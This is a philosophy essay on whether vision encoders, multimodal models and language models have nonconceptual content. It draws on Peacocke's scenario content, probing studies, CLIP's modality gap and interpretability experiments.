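James Van Cleve (2012) also defends a connection between the two claims. Schmidt thinks the existing defences fail and gives a new one based on which concepts a subject exercises, not which ones the subject has. Schmidt summarises it in *Yes, We Can* on The Brains Blog.

Philosophers in this debate ascribe contents partly to explain which beliefs are justified. In Schmidt's example, Dagmar believes that this cat is orange and that cats are animals, and infers that some animals are orange. The concepts she exercises, and the way she combines them, determine both what she believes and whether her inference justifies the conclusion. In another example, Mary Jane believes that Peter Parker is her neighbour and that Spider-Man is a superhero, but does not know that they are the same man. If the content of her beliefs contained only the man himself, and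 not her concepts of him, her belief that her neighbour is a superhero would wrongly count as justified. Schmidt therefore assigns Fregean contents to states in which the subject exercises concepts.

A nonconceptualist holds that people can have perceptual experiences without exercising all the concepts that specify them. That removes one reason for giving experiences Fregean contents, but it doesn't show that they have some other kind. Schmidt argues for another kind by appealing to what experience is like. A perceiver finds herself surrounded by a world, and Schmidt thinks Peacocke's scenario content captures this best. She adds that content should respect the perceiver's perspective. The content of a visual experience should not include the presence of an object that is hidden from view, because the perceiver has no visual justification for beliefs about it.

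The argument depends on aims that make sense for people but may not for an encoder. There is no agreed account of how an encoder's vector could justify anything, and no reason to assume that the encoder experiences itself as being in the middle of a scene. Without such an account or reason, Schmidt's principle can still classify a vector as the product of a process that exercises no concepts, but the argument that the vector has nonconceptual content lacks its main premises.

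### A frozen encoder with a new head

An engineer can give a network a new concept without changing its earlier states, which is hard to do with a person. Suppose again that the encoder from the case of the two reds, with the matching component attached, has vectors that represent shades for which the system has no concept by the standard of free recombination.

The engineer now freezes the encoder, so that further training cannot change its weights, and trains a new output head that reads its vectors. The head learns a label for B's shade. It can apply the label to a patch, a kettle or a door, and combine it with everything else the system registers about those objects. The system as a whole now has a concept of B's shade, at least by the standard of free recombination, but the encoder still produces the same vector for any given image.

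The case needs the matching component because without it, nothing would have used the second number before the head was attached. Attaching the head might then have given the vector a content about shade that it previously lacked, which would change what the vector represents. The dispute is about whether a vector that represents the same shade throughout can change from one kind of content to another.

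In Speaks's terms, B's vector no longer has relatively nonconceptual content, but only the system's relation to that content has changed, much as a man becomes an uncle when his sister has a child. Speaks, Byrne and Crowther can therefore all say that the new head does not change the kind of content. Duhau can agree and add that the head adds new vehicles to the system.

Bermúdez should also say that the content has not changed. On his view, the kind of content explains whether a type of state requires concepts. The encoder's states did not require the new concept before the system had it, and acquiring it does not make them require it. If their content was nonconceptual before, it still is. The same follows from Schmidt's principle, because the encoder produces its vector before the head runs, and so without exercising the new concept.

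Toribio's 2008 argument leads to a less definite answer. Before the change, the vector could not have conceptual content because the system lacked the concept, but the change removes that obstacle. If the kind of content depends on all the system's capacities, the same vector may now have conceptual content, even though the encoder produces it and the matching component responds to it as before. If only the capacities used to produce the vector count, the content has not changed, but the argument is then about the exercise of concepts, as Schmidt recommends. The second option seems better, since on the first the kind of content changes while what it was supposed to explain stays the same. Someone who thinks content always depends on everything that could use a vector might accept the first.

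Freezing an encoder does not by itself show that its states are nonconceptual. Toribio, in *Nonconceptualism and the Cognitive Impenetrability of Early Vision*, discusses a similar inference by Athanassios Raftopoulos, who holds that states of early vision are nonconceptual if and only if beliefs and other cognitive states cannot directly influence them. The new head cannot influence the frozen encoder, so the encoder meets this condition with respect to the head. Toribio objects that the absence of such influence does not show that a state requires no concepts. A frozen encoder's layers might contain a reusable ability to represent shades of any object, and its vectors might depend on that ability even though nothing outside the encoder could affect it.

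### Believing what one perceives

The ordinary idea that people believe what they perceive supports another argument against content nonconceptualism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Byrne and Speaks for this idea. If someone sees that a cup is yellow and believes what she sees, her belief and her experience share a content, so their contents cannot differ in kind. The state view easily accommodates this, since it allows a perception to have no content beyond that of the beliefs it would produce, even if the perceiver lacks the concepts for those beliefs.

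The argument may depend on an ambiguity in "what she believes", which could mean either the state of affairs her belief is about or the content under which she thinks of it. In The Brains Blog's *Introducing Modest Nonconceptualism*, Schmidt says that experience and belief often share a content given by the states of affairs they represent. A content nonconceptualist can therefore accept that people believe what they perceive, in the first sense, and still hold that perceiving a state of affairs and thinking of it involve different kinds of content.

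De Sá Pereira gives a reason to take the shared content seriously. A person can see the same green lawn in sunshine and under cloud and form thoughts about that very green. He thinks these thoughts inherit their content from perception, and that this is easiest to understand if she perceives the colour itself rather than a way it appears. But he also holds that other purposes call for contents made up of ways things appear, so a shared content would not rule out a further content that is not shared.

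Another difficulty is that the woman perceives the chip as red27 but believes only that it is red, so the two contents differ even on the possible-worlds theory. A defender of the argument can reply that her perception also represents the chip as red, and that she believes this part of the content. But then the argument shows at most that perception has some content of the same kind as belief. It doesn't show this for the more specific content, which was supposed to distinguish perception from belief.

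### Images and captions in one space

Models such as CLIP appear to provide a counterpart to this argument. Training moves the vector for a picture of a red kettle towards the vector for the caption "a red kettle", which might seem to show that the image and the caption have the same content, or at least the same kind.

But CLIP's loss only compares the similarity of true pairs with that of false ones, so it doesn't require the vectors of a true pair to be equal or even particularly close. Suppose all the vectors have length 1, and an image and a caption have similarity s, the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. Add one more number, g, to the end of every image vector and −g to the end of every caption vector, then rescale all the vectors to length 1. The new similarity between an image and a caption is

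s′ = (s − g²)/(1 + g²).

Subtracting the same amount from every similarity doesn't change CLIP's probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the formula by the same factor. Dividing τ by 1 + g² compensates for the rescaling of the similarities. Every probability therefore stays the same, and so does the loss.

With g = 1, the similarity between an image and its own caption falls from 1 to 0, and the similarity between an unrelated image and caption falls from 0 to −0.5. The similarity between two unrelated images rises from 0 to 0.5. Each image is now more similar to an unrelated image than to its own caption, but the model matches images with captions as well as before.

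Real models have such a gap. *Mind the Gap* (Liang et al., 2022) found that CLIP places images and captions in separate regions of the space, with their average vectors about 0.82 apart. A gap was present before training, because each encoder, with random weights, produces vectors in its own narrow region, and contrastive training preserved the gap. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi et al., 2025) found that a few dimensions account for most of the gap. Experiments that controlled how much information images and captions shared in training traced the gap to an information imbalance, in which images contain much that their captions leave out.

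Neither the closeness nor the gap settles what kind of content the vectors have. Suppose an engineer used CLIP's method to train a model on photographs of employees and their staff numbers. Each photograph would end up closer to the right number than to the others, but nobody would say that a face and a staff number have the same kind of content. The vectors' equal length and their comparability by a similarity score are properties they have as vehicles. By the same reasoning, the gap might matter no more than a difference in typeface between two copies of a book. And if images simply carry more information than captions, Speaks's remark about richness applies here too, since carrying more information doesn't require carrying a different kind.

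Better evidence would come from testing how other components use the vectors. A researcher could train a component on caption vectors alone, then give it image vectors and see whether it treats a pictured red kettle as it treats a described one. She could also check whether replacing the part of each vector that registers colour has the same effect on both. If so, the two vectors would be interchangeable for these purposes, which would be some reason to assign them a common content. It would not show that this content is the kind beliefs have, since a text encoder produces a vector for "a red kettle" whether or not anything in the system believes that there is one.

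## Which system would have to have the concepts

To apply state nonconceptualism to a network, we have to know which system's concepts matter. This question doesn't arise for human perception, because the person who sees a chip as red27 is also the one who has or lacks the concept *red27*. But an AI product usually contains several nested systems, and one may have a concept that another lacks.

### Three candidates for one vector

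In the example of the two reds, the encoder gives patch B the vector (0.90, 0.26). Suppose the encoder's training gave the second number the function of registering shade, so that the vector represents B's shade wherever engineers install the encoder.

The smallest candidate is the encoder alone, whose only output is the vector. A larger one is a multimodal model, where a small network called the projector converts the encoder's vectors into inputs for a language model. Suppose this language model responds only to the first number, so its answers about patches A and B never differ. The largest candidate is the same model with tools and memory, such as a program that returns the colour code of any pixel and a file where the model can store notes.

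The table shows whether each candidate has a concept of B's shade under three of the standards for having a concept. Discrimination here means that the system's outputs for A and B differ.

| | Discrimination | Free recombination | Stating reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | Yes. Its vectors for A and B differ. | Only if it registers the shade in the same way for every object. | No. It produces no language. |
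| Multimodal model | No. It gives the same answers for A and B. | No, although it may have the concept *red*. | No. At most, it can state reasons for calling the patch red. |
| Model with tools and notes | Yes. It can compare colour codes and pick B's sample. | Yes. It can store B's code and apply it to a kettle or a door. | Perhaps. It can cite the code, but it is debatable whether the text states reasons of its own. |

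The vector is the same in all three rows. But by the standard of discrimination, the encoder has a concept of B's shade, the model that contains the encoder does not, and the system with the colour program does, even though that program never reads the vector.

A system may have the concept without needing it to produce the vector. Disconnecting the colour program would leave the vector unchanged, which suggests that the largest system doesn't need its concept of the shade either. Someone could object that disconnecting the program leaves a different system, the multimodal model, rather than the same system without the concept. This objection is weak for a tool that users switch on and off, but stronger for a component that was present throughout training.

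The colour code may also supply the wrong concept. On Crane's account of canonical specifications, a concept counts only if it reveals how the state presents the shade. A code that gives amounts of red, green and blue may not match the way the encoder groups shades.

The system that is in the state should be the one whose concepts we ask about, unless someone can explain how a part's states belong to the whole. If we attribute the state to the encoder but the concepts to the whole model, state nonconceptualism becomes too easy to establish. For example, a pacemaker has states that represent the intervals between heartbeats, and a patient can have a pacemaker without having the concept of a millisecond, but nothing follows from this about the patient's mind.

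### An encoder without any concepts

By the stricter standards, an encoder may have no concepts at all. Peacocke used the name "autonomy thesis" for the claim that a thinker can represent the world nonconceptually without having any concepts, and he argued against it in 1992. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that a creature has genuine spatial content only if it grasps its surroundings in a minimally objective way. To do so, it must combine what it perceives at different times into one representation of the layout, and recognise a place when it returns. This requires it to represent its own changing position, which Peacocke thought it could do only with at least a rudimentary first-person concept. He concluded that a creature with no concepts could not have spatial content.

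Bermúdez replied in 1994 that representing the layout of a place and representing one's own location in it do depend on each other, but that neither requires a concept. An animal can have what he calls a nonconceptual point of view, for example because vision also carries information about the animal's own position and movement. Peacocke at first rejected this reply, but by 2002 he had accepted the autonomy thesis for much the same reason.

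His change of mind helps the case for spatial content in vision encoders less than it might seem to, because he and Bermúdez disagreed only about the last step. A typical image encoder processes each image separately, so it keeps no record of a layout from one image to the next and cannot recognise a place from an earlier image. It also has no position of its own to track. If spatial content requires those abilities, the encoder alone has no such content, whether or not it has concepts. A network that steers a robot and updates a map from successive images would be a better candidate.

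A defender of the encoder could point out that the argument is only about space, whereas our vector represents a shade. She could also reject the argument's starting point. If content depends on function, a state in early vision can represent an edge because the mechanism that produces it evolved to detect edges, even if the creature has no map of its surroundings. The same could be true of an encoder's activation. So whether an encoder can represent space without concepts depends more on which theory of content is right than on the first-person concept.

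### Learning a concept from activations

The argument from learning also favours states that require no concepts. It holds that a child must see things as red before she can acquire the concept *red*. Adina Roskies argued in 2008 that anyone who denies that nonconceptual perception plays this part in learning must hold that such concepts are innate, a view she considers unacceptable.

The training of the new head on the frozen encoder offers an analogue. Suppose the head has only to tell B's shade from A's. For an activation a, the head computes the probability that the shade is B's as

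p = σ(w·a + b),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The label y is 1 for B and 0 for A. Each example contributes (p − y)a to the gradient, and the training algorithm changes w by subtracting a small multiple of the total. If w and b start at zero, p is 0.5 for both patches and the total is

0.5 × (0.90, 0.20) − 0.5 × (0.90, 0.26) = (0, −0.03).

The first step therefore leaves the weight on the first number at zero and raises the weight on the second. The head learns from a difference already in the vectors, so the encoder cannot have needed the head's concept to produce them.

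The analogue is weaker than the original as an argument about content. An encoder with random weights would normally also give A and B different vectors, and a head could learn from them even though they represent nothing, since no training has given them a function. The head needs only a difference between the two vectors, whereas the argument about the child requires that things already look red to her.

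Engineers also often train all the parts of a network together. The encoder's vectors then change while the later layers learn to use them, so the finished vector may never exist without the concept.

### States below the level of the person

Cognitive scientists had a similar problem with bearers long before multimodal models existed. Many linguists explain how people understand sentences by crediting them with tacit knowledge of grammatical rules, although most speakers lack the concepts in which linguists state the rules. Most people also have no concept of the zero-crossings that Crane discusses, which come from David Marr's theory of vision. Suppose the brightness along a row of pixels is 10, 10, 12, 20, 28, 30, 30. The differences between neighbours are 0, 2, 8, 8, 2, 0, and the differences between those are 2, 6, 0, −6, −2. The last series crosses zero in the middle of the rise in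 brightness, where there is likely to be an edge.

Stephen Stich and Martin Davies wrote about such subpersonal states, which philosophers also call subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief. A state isn't nonconceptual just because the person is unaware of it. Someone who unconsciously believes that the earth revolves around the sun still needs the concepts *earth* and *sun*. The important difference between subpersonal states and beliefs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that subpersonal states are insulated from inference. A speaker's representation of a grammatical rule doesn't combine with her beliefs to produce new conclusions, and her visual system registers zero-crossings whatever she believes.

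McDowell allows these states only "as if" content because he thinks only the person or animal perceives, and scientists describe its mechanisms as if those mechanisms perceived too. Such descriptions may help explain what enables the person to see without being literally true. Tyler Burge and Frances Egan, among others, have defended accounts on which subpersonal content is real.

If McDowell is right, the encoder's states have no content and so cannot be nonconceptual representations, which rules out the encoder as a candidate. The multimodal model does not automatically replace it, because McDowell contrasts a mechanism with the person or animal it belongs to, and a multimodal model isn't obviously either. His followers could say that all three candidates have only "as if" content.

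In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues for the more generous view that language models can have tacit knowledge as Davies defined it in 1990. Tacit knowledge requires more than behaviour that fits a rule, but the rule need not be stored explicitly in a database. Davies set three conditions. The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings. Inputs that are alike in meaning must produce their outputs through a common cause inside the system. Those inputs must also share a property that leads the system to process them through that cause.

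Budding's example is a network that completes sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and sentences about the Brandenburg Gate with "Berlin". If the network has memorised each sentence separately, changing one of its internal links will alter one answer. If its answers about the Eiffel Tower have a common cause inside the network, changing that cause will alter all of those answers.

Davies thought that networks fail the last condition, because the pattern of activation for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns need only be close together, as embeddings of similar words are. As evidence for a common cause, she cites experiments in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the weights of GPT-J, an early language model, so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change usually carried over to paraphrases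 and mostly did not affect unrelated facts. Budding accepts that neither result was perfect, and that Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits in other parts of the network worked about as well. That makes it doubtful that the original method found where the network stores the fact.

Budding notes that a speaker may tacitly know a grammatical rule without having the concepts to specify it, but doesn't pursue the question of conceptual content. The Eiffel Tower example wouldn't settle that question, because a model that answers many differently worded questions about the tower may well have the concepts needed to state where it is. Tacit knowledge would support state nonconceptualism only if the model lacked a concept that we need to describe what it tacitly knows. Davies's common causes could even be evidence that the model has concepts, since on Heck's account a concept is a single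 ability that explains many different thoughts.

### Do language models have concepts?

Whether the multimodal model has concepts depends mainly on its language model. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argue that a model has a basic form of conceptual understanding when it forms a direction in its activation space that connects the diverse manifestations of one thing.

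Patrick Butlin argued in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021) that models which only continue text perform purely linguistic tasks, and so cannot represent the objects that words are about. He was more optimistic about chatbots that perform tasks involving the world outside language. These could acquire concepts from human speakers, much as someone can talk about elms while relying on others to identify them. On his view, a system that gives a language model tools may therefore be a better candidate for having concepts than the model alone.

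Recent experiments bear on the standard of free recombination. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, uses a technique called the Jacobian lens on the company's Claude models. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later on. To find these directions at layer ℓ, the researchers compute

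J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at position t in the text, h_final,t′ is the last layer's activation at the same or a later position t′, and E is the average over positions and a thousand prompts. Averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one prompt.

The researchers then replaced the direction for "France" with the direction for "China" while the model processed phrases such as "the capital of France is". If the model has a reusable representation of a country, the same replacement should give China's capital in one sentence and China's language in another, as it did in this example. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the expected answer came first in 76 (40 per cent), and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the replacement.

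This is limited evidence for separate, reusable abilities of the kind Heck requires. The trials covered only sixteen ways of completing a phrase, and about half failed even at double strength. Replacements worked best with countries and poorly with number words. The researchers suggest that the model may handle small numbers in some other way, or that the lens may not find the right directions for them.

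Other trials in the same study tested inference, which Brandom's parrot lacks. A model completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" normally answers 8. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, replacements of this kind produced the corresponding answer in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The model therefore draws different conclusions from different representations, which more demanding accounts of concepts require. McDowell's standard would require the model to treat the fact that the animal is a spider as a reason for its answer, which these trials do not show.

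### Information that answers do not use

In the hypothetical multimodal model, the language model doesn't use a number that the encoder supplies. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found something similar in existing multimodal models, each of which joins one of four encoders to the same language model. The developers had kept the encoders frozen, so each encoder produced the same vectors inside the model as outside it.

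In three of their six tasks, the model received one picture with a marked point and another with four lettered points, and had to choose the lettered point that corresponded to the marked one. The researchers also tested the encoder directly, by comparing the vectors for the patches at these points and choosing the lettered point whose vector was most similar to that of the marked point. The matching component follows the same rule in the case of the two reds. The other three tasks were to say which of two objects was closer, which of two pictures matched another in style, and which of three or four pictures showed a different object.

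The table gives their results for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, as percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Chance | Encoder's vectors | Multimodal model | Model given a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching points in two views of a scene | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Matching parts of similar objects | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Matching parts with the same use | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
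| Judging which object is closer | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Matching artistic style | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Finding the different object | 25–33 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

The multimodal model did little better with a picture than without one, and in two of the tasks it did worse. All four encoders outperformed the models built on them in every task. The average gap ranged from about 15 percentage points for parts of similar objects to 45 for points in two views of a scene.

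Fu and colleagues then looked for where the information is lost. In four tasks they applied the same kind of test to the image vectors inside the projector and the language model, and it generally worked about as well there, except for some sharp drops in the last layer. Adding learned vectors to the prompt, which should help if the problem is only in how the model processes the question, made little difference. They also trained each part of the model separately on 5,000 examples, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Training the language model gave the largest improvement in most tasks, and in the matching tasks it also increased the model's attention to the marked points.

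The comparison is not entirely fair to the multimodal models. The researchers' rule already specified which points to compare, whereas the models had to find the lettered points and relate them to the question. The gap may partly reflect trouble finding the points. The researchers also trained a special output head on the encoder to judge distance. The multimodal models are also older and open, and current systems may do better.

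Other researchers have found similar losses. In *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), a probe on BLIP-2's visual features scored 98.0 on a standard set of photographs, while the model's written answers scored 38.0. For InstructBLIP, a related model, the scores were 98.0 and 70.0. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested how well four models judge the slant of a surface from its texture. Probes found the geometric information in the models' vision modules, which suggests that the failure arises where visual information passes to the language model.

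Sometimes the problem is in the encoder. *Response Wide Shut?* also found that vision encoders capture the arrangement of objects poorly. But an unsuccessful probe does not show that the information is missing. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) probed 14 frozen encoders using the average of each image's features. It warns that a score close to that of probes trained on shuffled answers may reflect the limits of this method.

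There is also no fixed boundary between an encoder that perceives and a language model that thinks. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025), researchers reduced the context in the visual vectors of three models, and the language model could largely make up for the loss. The smallest candidate may therefore contribute more in some cases than in others.

### Why a failure to report may not show a missing concept

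Someone wearing thick gloves may be unable to tell whether a block is square, even though she knows what a square is. Likewise, a multimodal model may fail to identify which of two pictured objects is closer, yet answer correctly when a sentence gives it the two distances. It would then have the concept *closer* by the standard we apply to its other answers, but lack access to the information about depth in its own activations. Comparing a model's answers about pictures and descriptions is a simple check to make before concluding that it has no concept of what it fails to report.

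How a failure is repaired can also help explain it. When Fu and colleagues improved a model by training it on 5,000 examples, they may have given it better access to its visual information, or they may have taught it a new concept. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, avoided this ambiguity by leaving the weights unchanged. They used the attention in a model's deeper layers to find the parts of an image relevant to a question, then highlighted those parts. Accuracy improved in several families of models. Since the models had learned nothing new, the improvement is better explained by access than by a new concept.

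These cases are not enough to show that the whole model has nonconceptual content. An activation represents something only if later processing uses the information it carries, and in Fu's models the language model often did not use it. A better case would be one where a model uses information for one purpose but cannot report it.

In the Anthropic study, Claude continued passages that had line breaks at a fixed width, which requires keeping track of how many characters are in a line. During this task, the researchers found no numbers among the words that the Jacobian lens ranked highest. When they asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared among those words and the model answered "46". They then replaced the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. This changed the answer to "65" but had no effect on where the model broke its lines. The results followed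 this pattern across eleven passages.

The model must have the concept of a count in some sense, because it can report the number and give its first letter. But it does not seem to exercise that concept when it breaks a line. Schmidt's proposal depends on which concepts a subject exercises, so by that standard the model's state while breaking lines may be nonconceptual. If the definition depends instead on which concepts a subject has, we would need to know whether a model without the concept could also track line length, and the experiment did not test that.

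What the lens misses may still be conceptual. The researchers split the model's vectors for nameable concepts into a part made up of a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of a typical vector's variance, but replacing it with another concept's put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they replaced the remainder. The remainder has little direct influence on what the model reports, but it belongs to vectors for concepts that the model can name. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it can miss those that take several.

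## Scenario content and ability-based content in vision models

A content nonconceptualist has to explain what perceptual content consists of, if not concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most developed explanation is Christopher Peacocke's, from 1992. He specified what someone sees by the ways of filling the space around her that would make her perception correct. Two years earlier, Adrian Cussins had specified content by what a creature can do. Both ideas can be tried on vision models, because some compute the positions of surfaces and others control robots.

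### Building a scenario

Peacocke takes an origin and axes from the perceiver's body. The origin might be the middle of her chest, and the axes run to her right, upwards and straight ahead. The theorist uses these to locate the points that the perceiver can just tell apart in her perceptual field. For each point, the theorist records whether a surface occupies it and, if so, the surface's orientation, solidity, hue, brightness and saturation.

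Let P be the set of these points, and let V(p) be the set of values that her experience leaves open for point p. V(p) may contain several values, because people cannot tell very similar ones apart. A filling f assigns a value to every point in the space around her, including those she cannot see. The scenario content of her experience is

S = {f : f(p) ∈ V(p) for every p in P},

and her experience is correct if and only if S contains the way the space is actually filled.

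In a small example, P has just three points, and only orientation and hue matter. Each point is either empty or holds a surface that faces her, slants left or slants right, and the surface is red27, red29, green or blue. That makes 1 + 3 × 4 = 13 values for each point, and 13³ = 2,197 possible fillings. She sees a red27 surface facing her at p₁ and nothing at p₂. At p₃ she sees a red surface that slants left, but the light there is too dim for her to tell which red it is. Her experience therefore leaves open these values:

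V(p₁) = {(facing, red27)}
V(p₂) = {empty}
V(p₃) = {(left, red27), (left, red29)}

Only two of the 2,197 fillings belong to S. Her experience is correct if the surface at p₃ is red29 and slants left, and incorrect if that surface is blue or if there is a surface at p₂.

If we add a point p₄ behind the surface at p₁, where she can see nothing, S grows to 26 members, because p₄ is not in P and can therefore take any of its 13 values in S. This meets Schmidt's demand that the content of an experience should not include objects hidden from view.

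The woman can have this experience without the concept *red27* or any units of length. Peacocke points out that people see an object as a definite distance away without seeing that distance in inches or centimetres.

Since S is a set of possibilities, Stalnaker could accept it and still deny that perception has a special kind of content. Scenario content differs in kind from the content of beliefs only if beliefs have a different kind of content, such as the Fregean thoughts Peacocke assigns to them.

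### A square that looks like a diamond

Scenario content misses part of how things look. A square with its corners at (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0) stands on one corner, and someone may see it as a tilted square or as an upright diamond. Every part of its surface has the same position, orientation and colour either way, so the scenario content is the same, but the figure looks different.

Peacocke therefore adds a second layer, proto-propositional content, which contains objects, properties and relations instead of concepts. Someone who sees the figure as a square perceives its symmetry about the bisectors of its sides (y = x and y = −x), while someone who sees it as a diamond perceives its symmetry about the bisectors of its angles (x = 0 and y = 0). Neither person needs the concepts of symmetry, side or angle. The figure has all four symmetries, so neither experience is mistaken.

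Michael Tye objects to Peacocke's further suggestion that experience can present a single property, such as being square, in different ways. Tye wants to explain what experiences are like by the properties they represent, so he cannot allow two experiences that represent the same properties to feel different. He proposes that both experiences represent the figure as square, but one also represents it as tilted and the other as upright. In this example the two accounts are close, since both add properties to the scenario. They disagree over whether a complete list of those properties would capture everything about how the figure looks.

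Both accounts suggest the same kind of test for a network. Suppose a component takes an encoder's vectors as input and completes partly hidden figures by mirroring the visible part. A researcher could give the encoder images of the tilted square, partly hidden, in different surroundings. If the surroundings changed the axis the component mirrored across, the encoder's vectors would carry information about the figure beyond where its surfaces are.

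Castellano (2018) raises a different problem in *Non-conceptualism, observational concepts, and the given*. Peacocke uses perceptual content to explain what it takes to have observational concepts such as *square*. Castellano argues that experiences with scenario content cannot present a perceiver with the circumstances in which such a concept applies. The three-point example suggests one reason to agree. S specifies what is at each point but does not group the points into things, and *square* applies to things.

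### Networks that recover geometry

Networks that reconstruct a scene from photographs come closest to Peacocke's account of scenario content. *VGGT* (2025), from the University of Oxford and Meta AI, introduced a transformer of the same name that takes one to several hundred images of a scene. In under a second, it estimates where each camera was and where the visible surfaces are. It has few built-in assumptions about three-dimensional space and learned from a large collection of images labelled with 3D information.

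As *OmniVGGT* (2025) explains, the network first uses the DINO encoder to turn image patches into vectors, called tokens, and adds further tokens for the cameras. It then alternates between attention within each image and attention across all the images. Finally, some output heads use the tokens to give every pixel a depth, a 3D position and a confidence value, while another describes the camera with four numbers for its rotation, three for its position and two for its field of view.

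The successor in *VGGT-Ω* (2026) outputs only depth maps and cameras, but these are enough to work out the positions, as *Latent Bridge* (2026) notes. If the pixel at (u, v) has depth d, then the surface it shows is at

x = d K⁻¹(u, v, 1)ᵀ

relative to the camera, where K is a 3 × 3 matrix that contains the focal length and the centre of the image. For a focal length of 500 pixels, a centre at (250, 250) and a depth of 2 metres, the pixel at (350, 250) shows a surface at (0.4, 0, 2), which is 40 centimetres to the right and 2 metres ahead.

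A point map and a depth map with its camera can carry the same content about where surfaces are in different formats. VGGT-Ω is trained using errors in the 3D positions, so training selects for correct positions even though the network never outputs them directly.

The table compares these maps with the parts of a scenario.

| Part of a scenario | What the maps provide |
|---|---|
| Whether there is a surface | The nearest surface in the direction of each pixel. The space in front of it counts as empty. |
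| Orientation | Not listed, but computable from neighbouring positions. |
| Solidity | Nothing. |
| Hue, brightness and saturation | Nothing. The input pixels record the light that reached the camera, which depends on the lighting as well as the surface. |
| Range of values left open | One position for each pixel, in VGGT with a confidence value. |
| Origin and axes | Those of a camera. |

A map determines a surface's orientation but doesn't necessarily represent it. For neighbouring points a, b and c on the surface, the cross product (b − a) × (c − a) is perpendicular to the surface. If a = (0, 0, 2), b = (0.1, 0, 2) and c = (0, 0.1, 2.1), the cross product is (0, −0.01, 0.01), so the surface leans back by 45 degrees. But if no component does this calculation or an equivalent one, nothing uses the information about orientation.

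The maps also give single values where a scenario allows a range. Read literally, a map that puts a surface at 2 metres is incorrect if the surface is at 2.001 metres. A theorist could allow a margin that widens as confidence falls, or treat two positions as the same if no later component responds to them differently. The second option is closer to Peacocke's idea, because his points are those the perceiver can tell apart. But it requires a component that uses the map, which a network that only produces 3D pictures for engineers may not have.

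Photographs also don't determine the overall scale of a scene. If someone doubled the size of the scene and all the distances between the cameras, every point would still appear at the same pixel, because a pixel depends only on the ratios between a point's coordinates. A network can sometimes estimate the scale from familiar objects, such as doors. If it recovers only the ratios, it does not represent definite distances, which people see even without using units. Its content is then weaker than the content Peacocke describes, and S has to include enlarged and reduced copies of every filling.

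### Whose origin it is

A camera's frame can differ from the body's frame if the camera can turn. Suppose a camera sits at the origin of a robot's body and an object is 2 metres straight ahead, at (0, 0, 2). If the camera turns 30 degrees to the right, the object's position in the camera's frame becomes (−1, 0, 1.73), while its position relative to the body stays the same. The robot can convert between the two frames if it knows the camera's angle, but it may not be able to work out that angle from the image alone.

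*VGGT-DP* (2025), which uses VGGT to control robots, describes the point maps as being in "world coordinates". Their origin is the camera that took the first input image, so choosing a different first image would change every number in the map without changing where anything is in the scene.

Any point can serve as an origin for listing coordinates. An origin is presumably the perceiver's own because directions from it matter to what she does, such as reaching to the left. Reconstructing a scene from someone else's photographs doesn't require using directions to guide action, so the maps may represent the layout of the scene without representing it as the space around a perceiver.

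A further question is whether the network's activations have the same content as the maps. *VGGT-DP* distinguishes the maps from the tokens that the robot's controller uses. The controller can read the tokens directly, so the maps need not affect the robot's behaviour. Since training selected the tokens for producing correct maps, they arguably represent the same positions in another format. But the controller may use only a small part of that information, such as where the edge of a cup is. If content depends on current use instead of training history, the tokens in the robot may have much less content than the maps.

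### Depth probes and caption embeddings

Vision encoders not built for geometry can also carry information about it. A researcher can test for depth by fitting one linear probe to the patch vectors, and for surface orientation by fitting three, one for each component of the direction perpendicular to the surface. In results of this general kind, Fu and colleagues obtained depth judgements from DINOv2, and *Anchored, Not Graded* used probes to find slant information.

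These results fall well short of a scenario, which needs a value for every point, because judging which of two objects is closer takes only a single comparison. Even a probe that estimates depth at every patch may do so partly from the patch's position in the image rather than from the scene. Many encoders mark that position in the patch's vector, and in photographs of rooms the floor at the bottom is usually close and the wall above it further away. If patches in the bottom row average 1.5 metres away and those in the middle row 4 metres, a probe can do fairly well on most rooms by guessing depth from position alone. A researcher can check for this by training a second probe on the positions alone.

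The researcher also chooses which quantity the probe predicts. She might train one probe on distance from the camera and another on height above the floor, and both might succeed with the same vectors. Their success would not tell her which quantity the vectors represent, if they represent either. To find out, she would have to shift the vectors for a patch in the direction that lowers the first probe's distance estimate and observe the rest of the network. If a later component then treated the patch as hiding what is behind it, she would have evidence that the network uses depth.

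A more basic problem with attributing scenario content to a caption-trained embedding such as CLIP's is that its training captions usually state that an object, such as a red kettle, is in view without specifying where each part of its surface is. Having a single vector for a whole image does not rule out scenario content, since one long vector could record the colour and position of every surface.

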